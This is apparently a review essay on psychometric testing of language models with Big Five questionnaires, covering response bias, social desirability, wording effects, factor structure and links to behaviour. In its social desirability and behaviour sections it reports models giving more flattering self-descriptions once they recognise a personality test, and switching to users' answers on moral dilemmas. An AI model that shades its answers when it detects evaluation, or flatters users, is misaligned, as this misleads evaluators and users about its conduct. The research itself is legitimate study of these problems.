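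The journal abstract limits its claim of reliable and valid measurements to "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations". The university's announcement, Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), says more broadly that chatbots' personality "can be reliably tested". But in the same announcement, Serapio-García warns that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and then behave aggressively in real tasks with the same prompts.

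A questionnaire that works for 1,250 personas still needs a separate check on the default assistant. The assistant is arguably a persona too, and it would be odd if a model could give coherent answers as a roofer or a nurse but not as an assistant. But psychologists can score a new person because that person comes from the population on which they calibrated the test. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) argues that a language model does not come from the human population behind the Big Five questionnaires. The default assistant does not come from the PersonaChat biographies either, since it is a product of post-training. Cronbach's alpha is a poor tool for checking the assistant's answers, because if they are identical in every run, the total score has no variance and the formula divides by zero.

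## Do the scores reflect traits or habits of answering?

An assistant that agrees with every item would look outgoing on a forward-keyed questionnaire about extraversion and anxious on a forward-keyed one about neuroticism. Its answers show response bias, a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale whatever the item says. The best-known form in people is acquiescence, the habit of agreeing.

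Reverse-keyed items can reveal a habit of agreeing regardless of content. In 2023 Sühr and colleagues found that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 tended to agree with both the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items for the same trait. Meyer and colleagues developed this check into a method for estimating how much of a score reflects the trait and how much reflects bias.

### Separating trait from bias

Meyer and colleagues write the answer of respondent i to item j as

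x(i, j) = m + k(j) × (θ(i) − m) + b(i) + ε(i, j)

Here m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5), and θ is the respondent's level of the trait. The key k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed item. The bias b is positive if the respondent leans towards agreement and negative if they lean towards disagreement, and ε is noise.

Averaging over many items removes most of the noise. Call the mean answer to the forward-keyed items F and the mean answer to the reverse-keyed items R, before any reversal of scores. The equation then gives

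F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

The trait pushes the two means in opposite directions, while the bias pushes them in the same direction. Subtracting R from F therefore cancels the bias, and adding them cancels the trait:

θ = m + (F − R) / 2

b = (F + R) / 2 − m

Take two invented respondents who answer the forward-keyed extraversion items identically:

| Respondent | F | R | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
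| First | 4.2 | 1.8 | 3 + 2.4 / 2 = 4.2 | 6.0 / 2 − 3 = 0 |
| Second | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3 + 0.4 / 2 = 3.2 | 8.0 / 2 − 3 = 1.0 |

The first respondent accepts the outgoing statements and rejects the withdrawn ones. The second accepts both, so its extraversion score is barely above the midpoint and its answers lean a full point towards agreement. Both would score 4.2 on a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items.

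If a respondent answers 3 to everything, the equations give a trait of 3 and a bias of 0, so the method scores uninformative answers as an average character. It also relies on the items applying to the respondent. A chatbot could reasonably reject both "I like to go to parties" and a statement about avoiding parties because it does neither, but the equations would give it a bias towards disagreement.

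### Fifty-six models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues gave the 300-item IPIP-NEO to 56 post-trained models, with each item in a fresh conversation and no biography to play. Forty-six were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI. For comparison, the researchers used an archive of answers from 20,993 people. On each of the five scales, 40 to 60 percent of the items are reverse-keyed, so the questionnaire is well suited to distinguishing traits from habits of answering.

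They then correlated F with R across respondents. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with a high F have a low R and the correlation is negative. If they differ mainly in bias, F and R rise together and the correlation is positive. This follows from the equations, provided trait and bias are independent of each other:

covariance of F and R = variance of b − variance of θ

| Trait | All 56 models | Without five models that never varied their answer | People |
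|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.73 | +0.63 | −0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.64 | +0.57 | −0.74 |
| Extraversion | +0.81 | +0.74 | −0.75 |
| Agreeableness | +0.61 | +0.55 | −0.69 |
| Neuroticism | +0.68 | +0.59 | −0.82 |

The correlations for models and people have opposite signs on every trait. The five models in the third column's heading gave the same number for all 300 items, and leaving them out weakens the correlations only a little. Trouble with negation doesn't explain the result either, since dropping the reverse-keyed items that contain a negation hardly changes the correlations.

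A correlation r between F and R also gives the share of the variation that is due to bias:

variance of b / (variance of θ + variance of b) = (1 + r) / 2

By this formula, bias accounts for 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models, depending on the trait, and for 9 to 16 percent of the variation between people. Noise in the answers moves both figures towards 50 percent, so the true gap between models and people is probably a little wider.

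These percentages describe differences between models. They do not mean that four fifths of any one model's score is bias. If every developer had trained its assistant to be equally agreeable, the models would hardly differ in agreeableness, and bias would account for most of the remaining differences even though the agreeableness was real. Models may well differ little in their traits. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) attributes only 3 percent of the variation in Big Five scores to differences between 244 models. But most models in Meyer and colleagues' data score near the midpoint of the trait scales, so a strong shared character isn't the obvious explanation.

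In the larger panel, the bias runs towards agreement in some models and towards disagreement in others. Sycophancy would not produce this mix, though it might lead a model to agree with its questionnaire as well as its users. All three models that Sühr and colleagues tested did lean towards agreement, with b between 0.3 and 0.75 (their measure of agree bias, which is exactly twice b, ranged from 0.6 to 1.5). The average for about a million people was close to zero.

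*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports a different habit, a bias towards the word "no". Braun gave five models questions about legal texts, first as a choice between two labels and then as a yes-or-no question. In English, all five chose the second label, or its equivalent "no", more often in the yes-or-no version. He then asked whether they disagreed, so that "no" stood for the first label. Four of the five said "no" more often than they had chosen the second label in the neutral version, and he takes this as a preference for the word itself. But all five said "no" less often than they had chosen the first label. This is the fairer comparison, so the evidence for that preference is weak. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish. A question about a contract clause is also very different from a personality item. Nobody has yet explained where these habits come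 from.

Bias doesn't explain every difference between models either. In Kriegmair and Wulff's word ratings, differences in how individual models rated particular words accounted for anywhere from 4.8 percent of the variation, for pleasantness, to 34.0 percent, for whether a word seems masculine or feminine. How a model differed from the others on one quality also helped predict how it differed on the rest. So models have stable peculiarities, but a questionnaire score can easily miss them.

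### Why unbalanced questionnaires look reliable

Bias, like a trait, can make the items of a scale correlate and so raise Cronbach's alpha. For example, a group of models might have a trait variance of 0.1, a bias variance of 0.9 and a noise variance of 1 in each item. Two forward-keyed items share both trait and bias, so their correlation is (0.1 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.5. Ten such items have an alpha of 0.91, which most researchers would call excellent.

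If five of the ten items are instead reverse-keyed, reversing their scores also reverses the sign of the bias, so a forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed item correlate at (0.1 − 0.9) / 2 = −0.4. Of the 45 pairs of items, 20 have the same key and 25 have opposite keys. The average correlation is therefore (20 × 0.5 − 25 × 0.4) / 45 = 0, so alpha is also 0, even though the models are the same.

Meyer and colleagues found this pattern across 29 scales and tasks, five from the IPIP-NEO and 24 about taking risks. The proportion of reverse-keyed items correlated with the average correlation between items at −0.95 in the models and −0.41 in people. In the models, scales with few or no reverse-keyed items had alphas of 0.85 to 0.96, while on balanced scales the correlations between items fell to about zero and alpha was sometimes negative. In people, balanced scales remained internally consistent. The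 tasks were as vulnerable as the questionnaires, because a model that always picks option B in a series of gambles looks consistently daring if B is always the risky choice.

Serapio-García and colleagues also used the IPIP-NEO in their study of 18 models. Its keys are nearly balanced, so bias alone can't produce a high alpha. The alphas of 0.95 and above for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o therefore suggest that the biographies in the prompts changed the content of the answers. The base models had several negative alphas, as one would expect if the prompts mostly changed which end of the scale the models favoured. These results are compatible with those of Meyer and colleagues, because Meyer and colleagues tested models without personas. Personas don't always help, however. Sühr and colleagues gave three older models 100 personas each, and only GPT-4 showed some separation between forward-keyed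 and reverse-keyed items.

An unbalanced questionnaire also shifts the score. If a proportion p of the items is reverse-keyed, the expected score after reversal is

score = θ + (1 − 2p) × b

The second invented respondent, with a trait of 3.2 and a bias of 1.0, scores 4.2 when no items are reverse-keyed, 3.7 when a quarter are, 3.2 when half are and 2.2 when all are. A researcher could therefore make the same model look clearly extraverted or clearly introverted by choosing the items. A questionnaire can also distort scores in this way by accident. If it has mostly forward-keyed items for openness and mostly reverse-keyed items for extraversion, a model that tends to agree but doesn't lean either way on either trait will look like a curious introvert.

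Meyer and colleagues scored each model twice, once from its forward-keyed items and once from its reverse-keyed items. The models' profiles changed more between the two scorings than the average human profile, which barely changed. This included leading models such as Claude Opus and GPT-5.4, and the shifts were larger for risk than for personality. A balanced questionnaire cancels the bias in the final score. Meyer and colleagues also suggest reversing the answer scale on half the items, which would be easier than writing new items, but they haven't tested it.

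### Social desirability

Reverse-keyed items can't show whether a model is choosing the flattering answer. Such a model agrees that it keeps its promises and disagrees that it breaks them, so the equations give it a high score on the trait. Removing response bias, as Meyer and colleagues define it, therefore doesn't remove the effect of social desirability.

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, detected social desirability bias in an earlier generation of models by varying how many of 100 Big Five items each prompt contained. When GPT-4 saw one item at a time, its scores lay between 2.87 and 3.64, near the midpoint. With 20 items at a time, its conscientiousness rose from 3.25 to 4.20 and its neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The five scores moved in the desirable direction by an average of 1.20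 human standard deviations. Going from one item to ten moved Llama 3's scores by 0.98 standard deviations and Claude 3 Opus's by 0.62, but the older Llama 2's by only 0.18.

The researchers think the models responded to signs that they were taking a personality test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source of five random items as a personality survey more than 90 percent of the time. When GPT-4 saw only one item but was told it was taking such a survey, its answers shifted about as much as when it saw five items at once. Acquiescence, a habit of agreeing, can't explain the pattern. It would push scores in the undesirable direction on a questionnaire made up entirely of reverse-keyed items, but GPT-4's scores on that version still moved in the desirable direction, by 0.54 standard deviations.

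*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested nine newer models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 invented people with known Big Five profiles and answered twice, once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. On an ordinary rating scale, the second instruction moved all five traits in the desirable direction in all nine models, and all 45 shifts were significant. When the researchers instead paired almost equally flattering statements about different traits and asked which fitted better, only four of the 45 shifts remained significant.

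The paired format recovered the intended profiles somewhat less well, though most correlations with them stayed above 0.50. It was at a disadvantage because it used only 30 answers instead of 60. The experiment shows that current models can make a persona look good when told to, but it doesn't measure how much they do this for the default assistant without being told.

A desirable answer may also be true. Developers train assistants to be patient and helpful, so a high agreeableness score could accurately describe how one behaves. But GPT-4 gave two different descriptions of itself depending on the length of the list, and at most one of them can be right, which is evidence against taking such scores at face value. To decide between the descriptions, researchers need to look at what the model does outside the questionnaire.

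### Wording and option order

Early work had already found that scores depend on seemingly trivial choices. In *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) compared three prompts that earlier research teams had used to give models personality tests. One offered lettered options, one offered numbered options, and one asked for a number from 1 to 5. ChatGPT's openness score was 4.48 with the first, 3.32 with the second and 2.57 with the third. They also tested reversing the order of the options. Across both kinds of comparison, the differences were statistically significant in 29 of 30 cases for ChatGPT and in 19 to 26 of 30 for each of three sizes of Llama 2. Reversing the order of the options makes little difference to people's scores.

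When the lettered options were in reverse order, Llama 2 13B scored exactly 4.0 on every one of the 60 neuroticism items, which is odd. If the items were the usual mix of anxious and calm statements and the researchers reversed the scores for the calm ones, the model must have agreed with every anxious statement and disagreed with every calm one, always to the same degree. It seems more likely that they averaged the answers without reversing any. In that case the scores reflect which end of the scale a model favoured, and ChatGPT's scores on all five traits, neuroticism included, fell together from one prompt to the next because the wording changed its response bias. The instability is real either way, but the 4.48 is not a reliable measure of ChatGPT's openness.

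*Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023) describes two kinds of failure in models from the same period. Some models changed their answers when the order of the options changed, and others chose the same option for most items regardless of the statement. The five models in the 2026 panel that never varied their answer show the second kind of failure.

Wording still matters in more recent studies. Tosato and colleagues, who also found instability when they reordered the questions, had a model write 100 paraphrases of each item and checked them by hand. In the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, paraphrasing added significantly to the variation caused by reordering alone, but it made no significant difference in the smaller models. Meyer and colleagues repeated their analysis with the options in both orders, with and without earlier items in view, and with two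 ways of reading the answers. The link between balanced keys and low reliability held in all ten conditions.

### Do stronger models escape the problem?

Meyer and colleagues tested mostly small, open models, while most people use large proprietary ones, which somewhat limits how far their findings apply. Half the models have no more than about 7.5 billion parameters, and a single correlation across all 56 mostly reflects the 46 open ones. The proprietary models had an average bias of 0.23 across the personality and risk scales, compared with 0.48 for the open models. On agreeableness and conscientiousness, the proprietary models' bias was no larger than the median person's.

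Model size alone does not seem to reduce the bias. Among the open models, the correlations between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the number of parameters ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 across the five traits, and none was statistically significant. The proprietary models may differ from the open ones in their post-training or in some other way that their developers haven't disclosed.

The proprietary models' bias was still about twice the human median on openness and extraversion, and F and R still did not show the strong negative correlation that they have in humans. The comparison with the median person understates the gap, because one person's estimated bias includes some random error. When Meyer and colleagues averaged over people to remove it, human bias dropped to 0.09. Ten proprietary models are too few to estimate precisely how much of the variation among them is bias, and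 the figure of 81 to 90 percent shouldn't be applied to them.

Social desirability bias, by contrast, seems to grow with model size. Salecha and colleagues found more of it in larger and newer models, and Tosato and colleagues found that larger models described themselves as more open, conscientious, extraverted and agreeable, and less neurotic, to a degree unusual in people. A balanced questionnaire can therefore correct for most of the response bias in a strong model, but a very favourable score may still reflect which answer sounds best.

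## Do language models differ from one another along the five human factors?

Even a questionnaire that cancelled every bias would not show that the five factors are the right ones for comparing models. There is fairly good evidence that models have learned how people's traits go together, for example that talkative people are often enthusiastic. This is easy to confuse with the claim that models themselves differ from one another along the same five dimensions, for which the evidence is poor. A novelist may know a great deal about how character traits combine, but this knowledge doesn't tell us how novelists differ from each other.

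### What models have learned about people

A survey of trait words produces a table of ratings, with a row for each person and a column for each adjective. A language model represents each word as a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers, learned from the texts where the word occurs. *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (Cutler and Condon, 2022) used these numbers in place of the ratings. Each row is then a feature of the model instead of a person, and two adjectives correlate if their values are similar across the features. The factor analysis is done as usual.

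This method frees researchers from having to shorten the list of words. The largest survey data set in English had about 300 people rating 1,710 adjectives, whereas Cutler and Condon could analyse all 18,000 or so of Allport and Odbert's terms. For their main comparison, they used 435 adjectives for which Goldberg and a colleague had already collected ratings. They then compared the factors from the two sources with a coefficient of congruence, which is usually calculated as

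congruence = Σ a(i) × b(i) / √(Σ a(i)² × Σ b(i)²)

where a(i) is the loading of adjective i on a factor in one data set and b(i) is its loading on the corresponding factor in the other. The result is 1 if the two sets of loadings are proportional. By a common rule of thumb, 0.85 counts as fair similarity and 0.95 as practically the same factor.

The first three factors had congruences of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79. The match held up reasonably well with other sets of adjectives, other models and other ways of querying them, but neuroticism and openness appeared only weakly and inconsistently. The study, which predates chat assistants, therefore recovered a good part of the human structure but not all five factors. Cutler and Condon accept that their data reflect the meanings of words rather than judgements of behaviour, because the lexical hypothesis holds that the two have the same structure. That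 is reasonable if the aim is to learn about people, but the table contains no respondents, so its factors can't describe differences between people or between models.

Two years later, Suh, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models*, did find all five. They showed models from the Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Mixtral families a personal story and asked for one adjective to describe its author. For each story they recorded the logarithm of the probability of each of Goldberg's 100 marker adjectives. Common adjectives tend to get high probabilities whoever the author is, so the researchers centred the values before analysing them. They then used singular value decomposition, a relative of factor analysis that finds the directions in which a table varies most. If s(1), s(2) and so on measure the sizes of these directions, the share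 of variance in the first five is

(s(1)² + … + s(5)²) / (sum of all the s²)

This came to 74.3 percent, and the researchers matched the five directions to extraversion, openness, agreeableness, neuroticism and conscientiousness, in that order.

The result is less impressive than it sounds because Suh and colleagues put the Big Five into both the rows and the columns of their table. GPT-4 had written the stories after being told which Big Five traits to show, and Goldberg had chosen the 100 adjectives because they mark the five factors. Something like the five factors was therefore likely to come out. The recovery was also uneven. With the base version of Llama 3 70B, the directions correctly identified whether an author was meant to be extraverted in 98.8 percent of cases, but only 65.5 percent for neuroticism and 66.7 percent for conscientiousness, where guessing would be right about half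 the time.

Models can also exaggerate the five-factor structure. In *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 play real people with known Big Five profiles. Its answers were more consistent than the people's own, and the factors were more distinct, so GPT-4 seems to have applied a theory of personality that was neater than the people's actual personalities.

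### One questionnaire, 244 models

To find out whether models differ along the five factors, researchers need a table in which each respondent is a model. Zierahn and colleagues built one for *Personality Without Persons?*, where they attributed only 3 percent of the variation in Big Five scores to differences between models.

The researchers first assessed content validity, which is whether a questionnaire's items are relevant to the trait and make sense for the respondent. This is usually done by having experts judge each item before anyone looks at scores. An earlier position paper, *LLMs Aren’t Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026), gave the example of "I leave my belongings around", which a chatbot can't sensibly accept or reject. The later study compared five Big Five inventories and found that items written for people did not reach sufficient content validity, but items adapted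 for language models could. The researchers then gave the best inventory to 244 models from 49 families. Their results are therefore harder to dismiss as a product of questions that don't apply to language models.

Because only 3 percent of the variance depends on the model, knowing which model produced a score is not much help in predicting it. If the scores had a standard deviation of 1 point overall, the part that depends on the model would have a standard deviation of √0.03, or about 0.17 points. The percentage is relative to whatever else varied in the data, so it doesn't mean that all 244 models gave the same answers.

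*Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that six models differed significantly on every trait except neuroticism. This looks like the opposite of the earlier result, but the two are compatible. A significance test only shows that a difference is larger than chance would produce, and with enough repeated answers, even a very small difference will be significant. Differences in response bias would also produce significant results.

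The more damaging result in the 244-model study concerns how the scales relate to one another. Four of the five merged into one, with correlations of 0.92 or more. If all pairs among four scales correlated at exactly 0.92, a single dimension would account for

(1 + 3 × 0.92) / 4 = 94 percent

of the variance in their standardised scores. For comparison, when GPT-4o played the biographies in the study by Serapio-García and colleagues, scales for different traits correlated at 0.42 on average. The characters that one model can play seem to differ in more separate ways than the models do.

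Social desirability is a good candidate for the merged dimension, though response bias could contribute as well. Zierahn and colleagues also compared base models with their post-trained versions, and the results suggested that post-training shifts scores towards socially desirable traits. If it shifts all these scores together, and more in some models than in others, scales that measure different things in people will correlate across models. The position paper describes a similar pattern in earlier research, in which models generally scored high on openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism, with mixed results for extraversion.

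The 244 models fall into families of about five, and models in a family often share training data and methods, so they are not independent cases. This makes the estimates less precise than the sample size suggests, but it seems unlikely that this alone made four scales correlate.

### Looking for the factors inside one model

Earlier studies had looked for the human factors in many sets of answers from a single model. Sühr and colleagues looked for them in the answers that their 100 personas gave to the BFI-2, a 60-item questionnaire. In people, the 12 items for each trait load mainly on one component, so the table of loadings shows five clear blocks. None of the three models produced these blocks under any prompt format.

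The researchers then ran a confirmatory factor analysis, in which the analyst specifies in advance which items belong to which factor and checks how well this arrangement reproduces the correlations. One measure of this is the comparative fit index, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0.95 is the usual minimum. The table gives the index for three arrangements, with Cronbach's alpha for comparison. The model figures come from the format that kept earlier answers in view. The last figure for people comes from a different Big Five questionnaire.

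| Respondents | Alpha | Fit: one factor per trait | Fit: three sub-scales per trait | Fit: all five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 personas | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 personas | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 personas | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

Alpha reveals little about structure. Llama 2's scales look more reliable than people's, but the five-factor model fits its answers very badly. The result for GPT-4 is less clear. People's answers also miss the 0.95 threshold for fit, and GPT-4's do about as well when each trait is analysed separately as a single factor. Dividing each trait into its sub-scales, such as sociability, assertiveness and energy level for extraversion, improves the fit for people but worsens it for GPT-4, so its personas seem to have had broad traits without the finer organisation. Some of the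 poor fit may come from the sample size, since 100 personas is rather small for 60 items.

Serapio-García and colleagues had more success with their biographies, at least in the larger post-trained models, but only 13 of their 18 models gave answers correlated enough to attempt a factor analysis. Sühr and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the 300-item questionnaire suits models better than the BFI-2, or because the PaLM models were better at simulating a range of people.

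Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, used no personas. They gave 365 people and three GPT models the HEXACO-60, which measures six traits, including honesty-humility, and a second questionnaire about four dark traits, including sadistic cruelty. Each model answered about 400 times while the researchers varied the setting that controls the randomness of its output. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which ruled out a factor analysis. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, fitting the six HEXACO factors produced impossible values or no solution. When the researchers let the factors emerge from the data, the first factor in both models consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, so the items had grouped largely by the direction of their wording. In GPT-3.5, honesty-humility correlated positively with all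 four dark traits, at about 0.41, while in people the correlations ranged from −0.33 to −0.57.

Peereboom and colleagues conclude that these traits may not exist in language models. That goes further than their data allow. Their respondents are repeated runs of one assistant, which differ only because of random sampling, and there is no strong reason to expect those differences to follow a theory of personality. A person who took the same test 400 times in a week would probably not produce six clear factors either. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis treats a model as a population, and that this would be inappropriate if a model is more like one individual. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) urges similar caution for another reason. It describes a study that inferred models' values from free-form text and largely recovered the circular arrangement of values found in people, which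 ordinary questionnaires had failed to recover. When a study finds no such structure in a model, the method may therefore be the reason.

### Why a human factor may not carry over

Because a factor summarises differences between people, it need not describe how any one of them changes. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* gives an example from a comparison of six data sets. Fear and avoidance always correlated positively across people, but the correlation varied widely within individuals over time. It was absent in one subgroup, and a few people were more likely to approach a situation when they felt afraid. Other researchers factor-analysed many repeated Big Five questionnaires from single individuals and also found that the group's factor structure did not reliably apply to each person.

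Psychologists disagree about whether a trait that causes differences between people must also have effects within each person. Borsboom (2017), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, restates his earlier view that differences in a trait may cause differences in test scores between people even if the trait has no causal role inside any one person. His critic Weinberger replies that a trait which causes anything must do so within a person. *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship* disputes the common belief that the five-factor structure can't be tested within individuals. But neither side can assume that a structure found between people will appear within one person. Similarly, a structure found across a model's runs, across its personas or between models may not appear at the other two levels.

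The five factors can also fail to appear in some human populations, so researchers can hardly assume that they will appear in language models. Studies in more than 50 societies had supported the Big Five, but mostly with literate, urban participants. In *How Universal Is the Big Five?*, Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues tested the factors among the Tsimane, forager-farmers in the Bolivian Amazon. They had 632 adults complete a translation of the 44-item Big Five Inventory and did not find the five factors. The factors also did not appear when 430 adults rated their spouses, or among Tsimane who had been to school or spoke Spanish. The data suggested two factors instead, one about prosocial behaviour and one about industriousness. Translation may have contributed to this result, since Tsimane has no single word for "enthusiasm" or "art".

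Psychometricians call the property that would justify the transfer measurement invariance. A questionnaire has it if

P(answer | trait level, group) = P(answer | trait level)

Measurement invariance requires that two respondents with the same level of a trait have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Suppose a person and a chatbot are equally conscientious, but the chatbot agrees more readily with any statement about keeping promises because post-training rewarded such statements. The chatbot will wrongly get the higher score. To test for invariance, researchers fit the same factor model to both groups and check whether the loadings match, then whether the baseline answers do. Sühr and colleagues did not reach these checks because the human factor model did not fit any language model's answers well enough.

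### Does similar post-training hide the five factors?

Defenders of the Big Five have a reasonable reply to the 244-model study. In *LLMs Aren’t Human*, Zierahn and colleagues themselves suggest that shared safety constraints could make models' profiles uniform. A factor analysis needs differences to work with. If two items measure the same trait with equal noise, their correlation is

r = variance of trait / (variance of trait + variance of noise)

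With a trait variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1, the correlation is 0.5. If post-training reduces the trait variance to 0.05 and the noise stays the same, the correlation falls to about 0.05, which is smaller than the margin of error for 244 respondents. The analysis would then miss the five traits even if they were real. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) found early evidence of this kind of narrowness within models, as a model's Big Five scores varied significantly less across many versions of the prompt than scores do across people.

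Adding variation improves the scales' internal consistency. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), models that played a range of personas had average alphas of 0.79 to 0.86 on the five scales, about the same as people. But this variation came from the prompts, so the result is further evidence that models have learned how human traits go together.

Too little variation between models explains the correlations of 0.92 less well, because it should leave the scales weakly and erratically correlated, and four of them were almost interchangeable. Models evidently vary in their answers, but mostly along one shared dimension. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* also found enough variation to report five replicable factors from items about machine behaviour, such as refusing too often.

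The reply seems more plausible if modified to say that post-training may have made models so alike in the five human traits that they now differ mostly in social desirability and response bias. This would explain the merged scales, but it would also mean that the Big Five are a poor way to compare the models people now use. Researchers could test it by post-training copies of one base model to have deliberately different characters, then giving them all the same questionnaire without a persona in the prompt. If five separate factors appeared across the copies, models would be capable of differing as people do, even though those released so far mostly don't.

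## Do trait scores predict what a model does and how users see it?

A questionnaire score can be useful if it predicts what a model does or how users see it, even if the five factors fit language models poorly. For example, if assistants with high agreeableness scores backed down more often when users disagreed with them, the questionnaire could give developers an inexpensive early warning of sycophancy.

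In people, a broad trait predicts any single behaviour weakly. For example, an agreeable person may refuse a favour because they have a train to catch. The correlation between a trait and a single behaviour rarely exceeds about 0.20, according to research that *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* traces back to Walter Mischel's 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*. At a correlation of 0.20, the two measures share only 4 percent of their variation (0.20 squared).

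Broad traits do better over many occasions, because accidents like the train average out. If a trait correlates at r with each of n behaviours, and the behaviours correlate at ρ with one another, the trait's correlation with their average is

r(n) = r × √n / √(1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If a trait correlates at r = 0.20 with each behaviour, and the behaviours have nothing in common except the trait, then any two behaviours correlate at ρ = 0.20² = 0.04. The trait then correlates at 0.71 with the average of 25 behaviours. A real and important trait can therefore correlate weakly with a single task, so any study that looks at a few tasks one by one is a hard test for the Big Five.

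### Twelve assistants and four tasks

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models: six small base models, their post-trained versions, and six larger assistants, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models completed the 44-item Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about self-regulation, which covers self-control and the pursuit of goals. Each model answered every item 27 times, with three repeats for each combination of three bland system prompts (one of them empty) and three randomness settings.

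The post-trained models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic than the base models. Extraversion and conscientiousness did not change significantly. Answers also varied less on every trait except agreeableness. The paper puts the rise in openness at about 1.5 standard deviations, but this looks like a misreading of its own statistics. The number comes from a logistic regression that predicts, from a model's scores, whether the model has had post-training. In such a regression, a score one standard deviation higher multiplies the odds by e^β, and for openness this is

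e^1.48 ≈ 4.4

Openness therefore separates the two groups well, but the coefficient doesn't give the distance between their averages.

Han and colleagues then gave the 12 post-trained models four tasks adapted from psychology.

| Task | What the model does | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Chooses how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over, when a bad card costs points and ends the game | Turning over more cards |
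| Implicit bias | Assigns words such as "peace" and "hostile" to one of two social groups | Following stereotypes |
| Honesty | Answers a factual question and rates its confidence, then rates its confidence in the same answer again | Overconfidence, or a change between the two ratings |
| Sycophancy | Answers yes or no to a moral dilemma, then answers again after the user has argued for the opposite | Switching to the user's answer |

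There were five behaviours to predict, counting the two measures of honesty separately. For each model, the researchers tested whether its trait scores were related to each behaviour and whether the direction matched research on people. About 24 percent of the relationships tested were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those were in the expected direction, compared with the 50 percent that chance would produce.

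Of the links, 24 percent were significant, whereas chance alone would make only about 5 percent significant at the usual threshold. Scores and behaviour may well be connected, but human psychology is a poor guide to how. When the researchers pooled several models, higher agreeableness went with more sycophancy among the large ones and less among the small ones. Agreeableness still matched expectations best overall, with 75 percent of its significant links in the expected direction, against 30 percent for neuroticism. Larger models also tended to match expectations more often. In Qwen3 235B, 82 percent of all links had the expected direction, but it was the only one of 12 models that clearly beat chance, so this is weak evidence.

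Most of this analysis compares runs of the same model, whereas the human figure of 0.20 comes from comparing different people. An assistant has much the same character whether its system prompt is empty or reads "You are a helpful assistant", so the runs varied little in personality. The results show that small fluctuations in a model's self-description don't predict what it does. They are less informative about whether a model that consistently scores higher on a trait than another also behaves differently.

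Giving the models a persona should produce larger differences. Han and colleagues prompted them to be agreeable, using three methods from earlier research, and again used logistic regression, this time to predict whether the prompt contained the persona. Self-reported agreeableness was a strong predictor, but sycophancy in the answers to the dilemmas was a very weak one. The coefficients were 3.95 and 0.03, so a one-standard-deviation rise in the agreeableness score multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 52, while the same rise in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03.

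Across the three prompting methods, the coefficients for sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, and at least one was significant, so the persona may have had a small effect. A persona with strong self-regulation raised the self-regulation score on the questionnaire but had no significant effect on risk-taking with any of the methods.

The sycophancy task may also have been a poor test of agreeableness. The model could answer only yes or no, so it could not disagree kindly or tactfully. The dilemmas had no objectively correct answer, and a person can be very agreeable and still have firm moral views.

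### Asking about the behaviour itself

Several of the same researchers considered whether the Big Five was too broad to predict what a model does. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues compared it with questions based on the theory of planned behaviour. In this theory, people act on their intentions, which depend on their attitude to the behaviour, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. The questions name the behaviour and the setting, as in "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully". In people, intentions measured this way correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

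The study used 11 assistants, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, and the same four kinds of task. Each task had two versions of the questionnaire, which asked about contrasting policies. For sycophancy, one version asked about relying on independent judgement and the other about deferring when uncertain. The two versions and 27 combinations of settings gave about 54 results per model and task. In the most favourable condition, the task followed the questionnaire in the same conversation, so the model could see its earlier answers but had not been told to act on them.

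In this condition, the specific questions predicted risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy with an average correlation of 0.40, which is in the human range. (Including implicit bias, where the correlation was negative, lowers the average to 0.25.) The Big Five reached only 0.06 to 0.07 on the same three tasks, even though the researchers used the better of two relevant traits for each. Across all combinations of model, task and trait, 3 of 88 correlations were significant, compared with about four expected by chance, and only one of the three had the expected sign.

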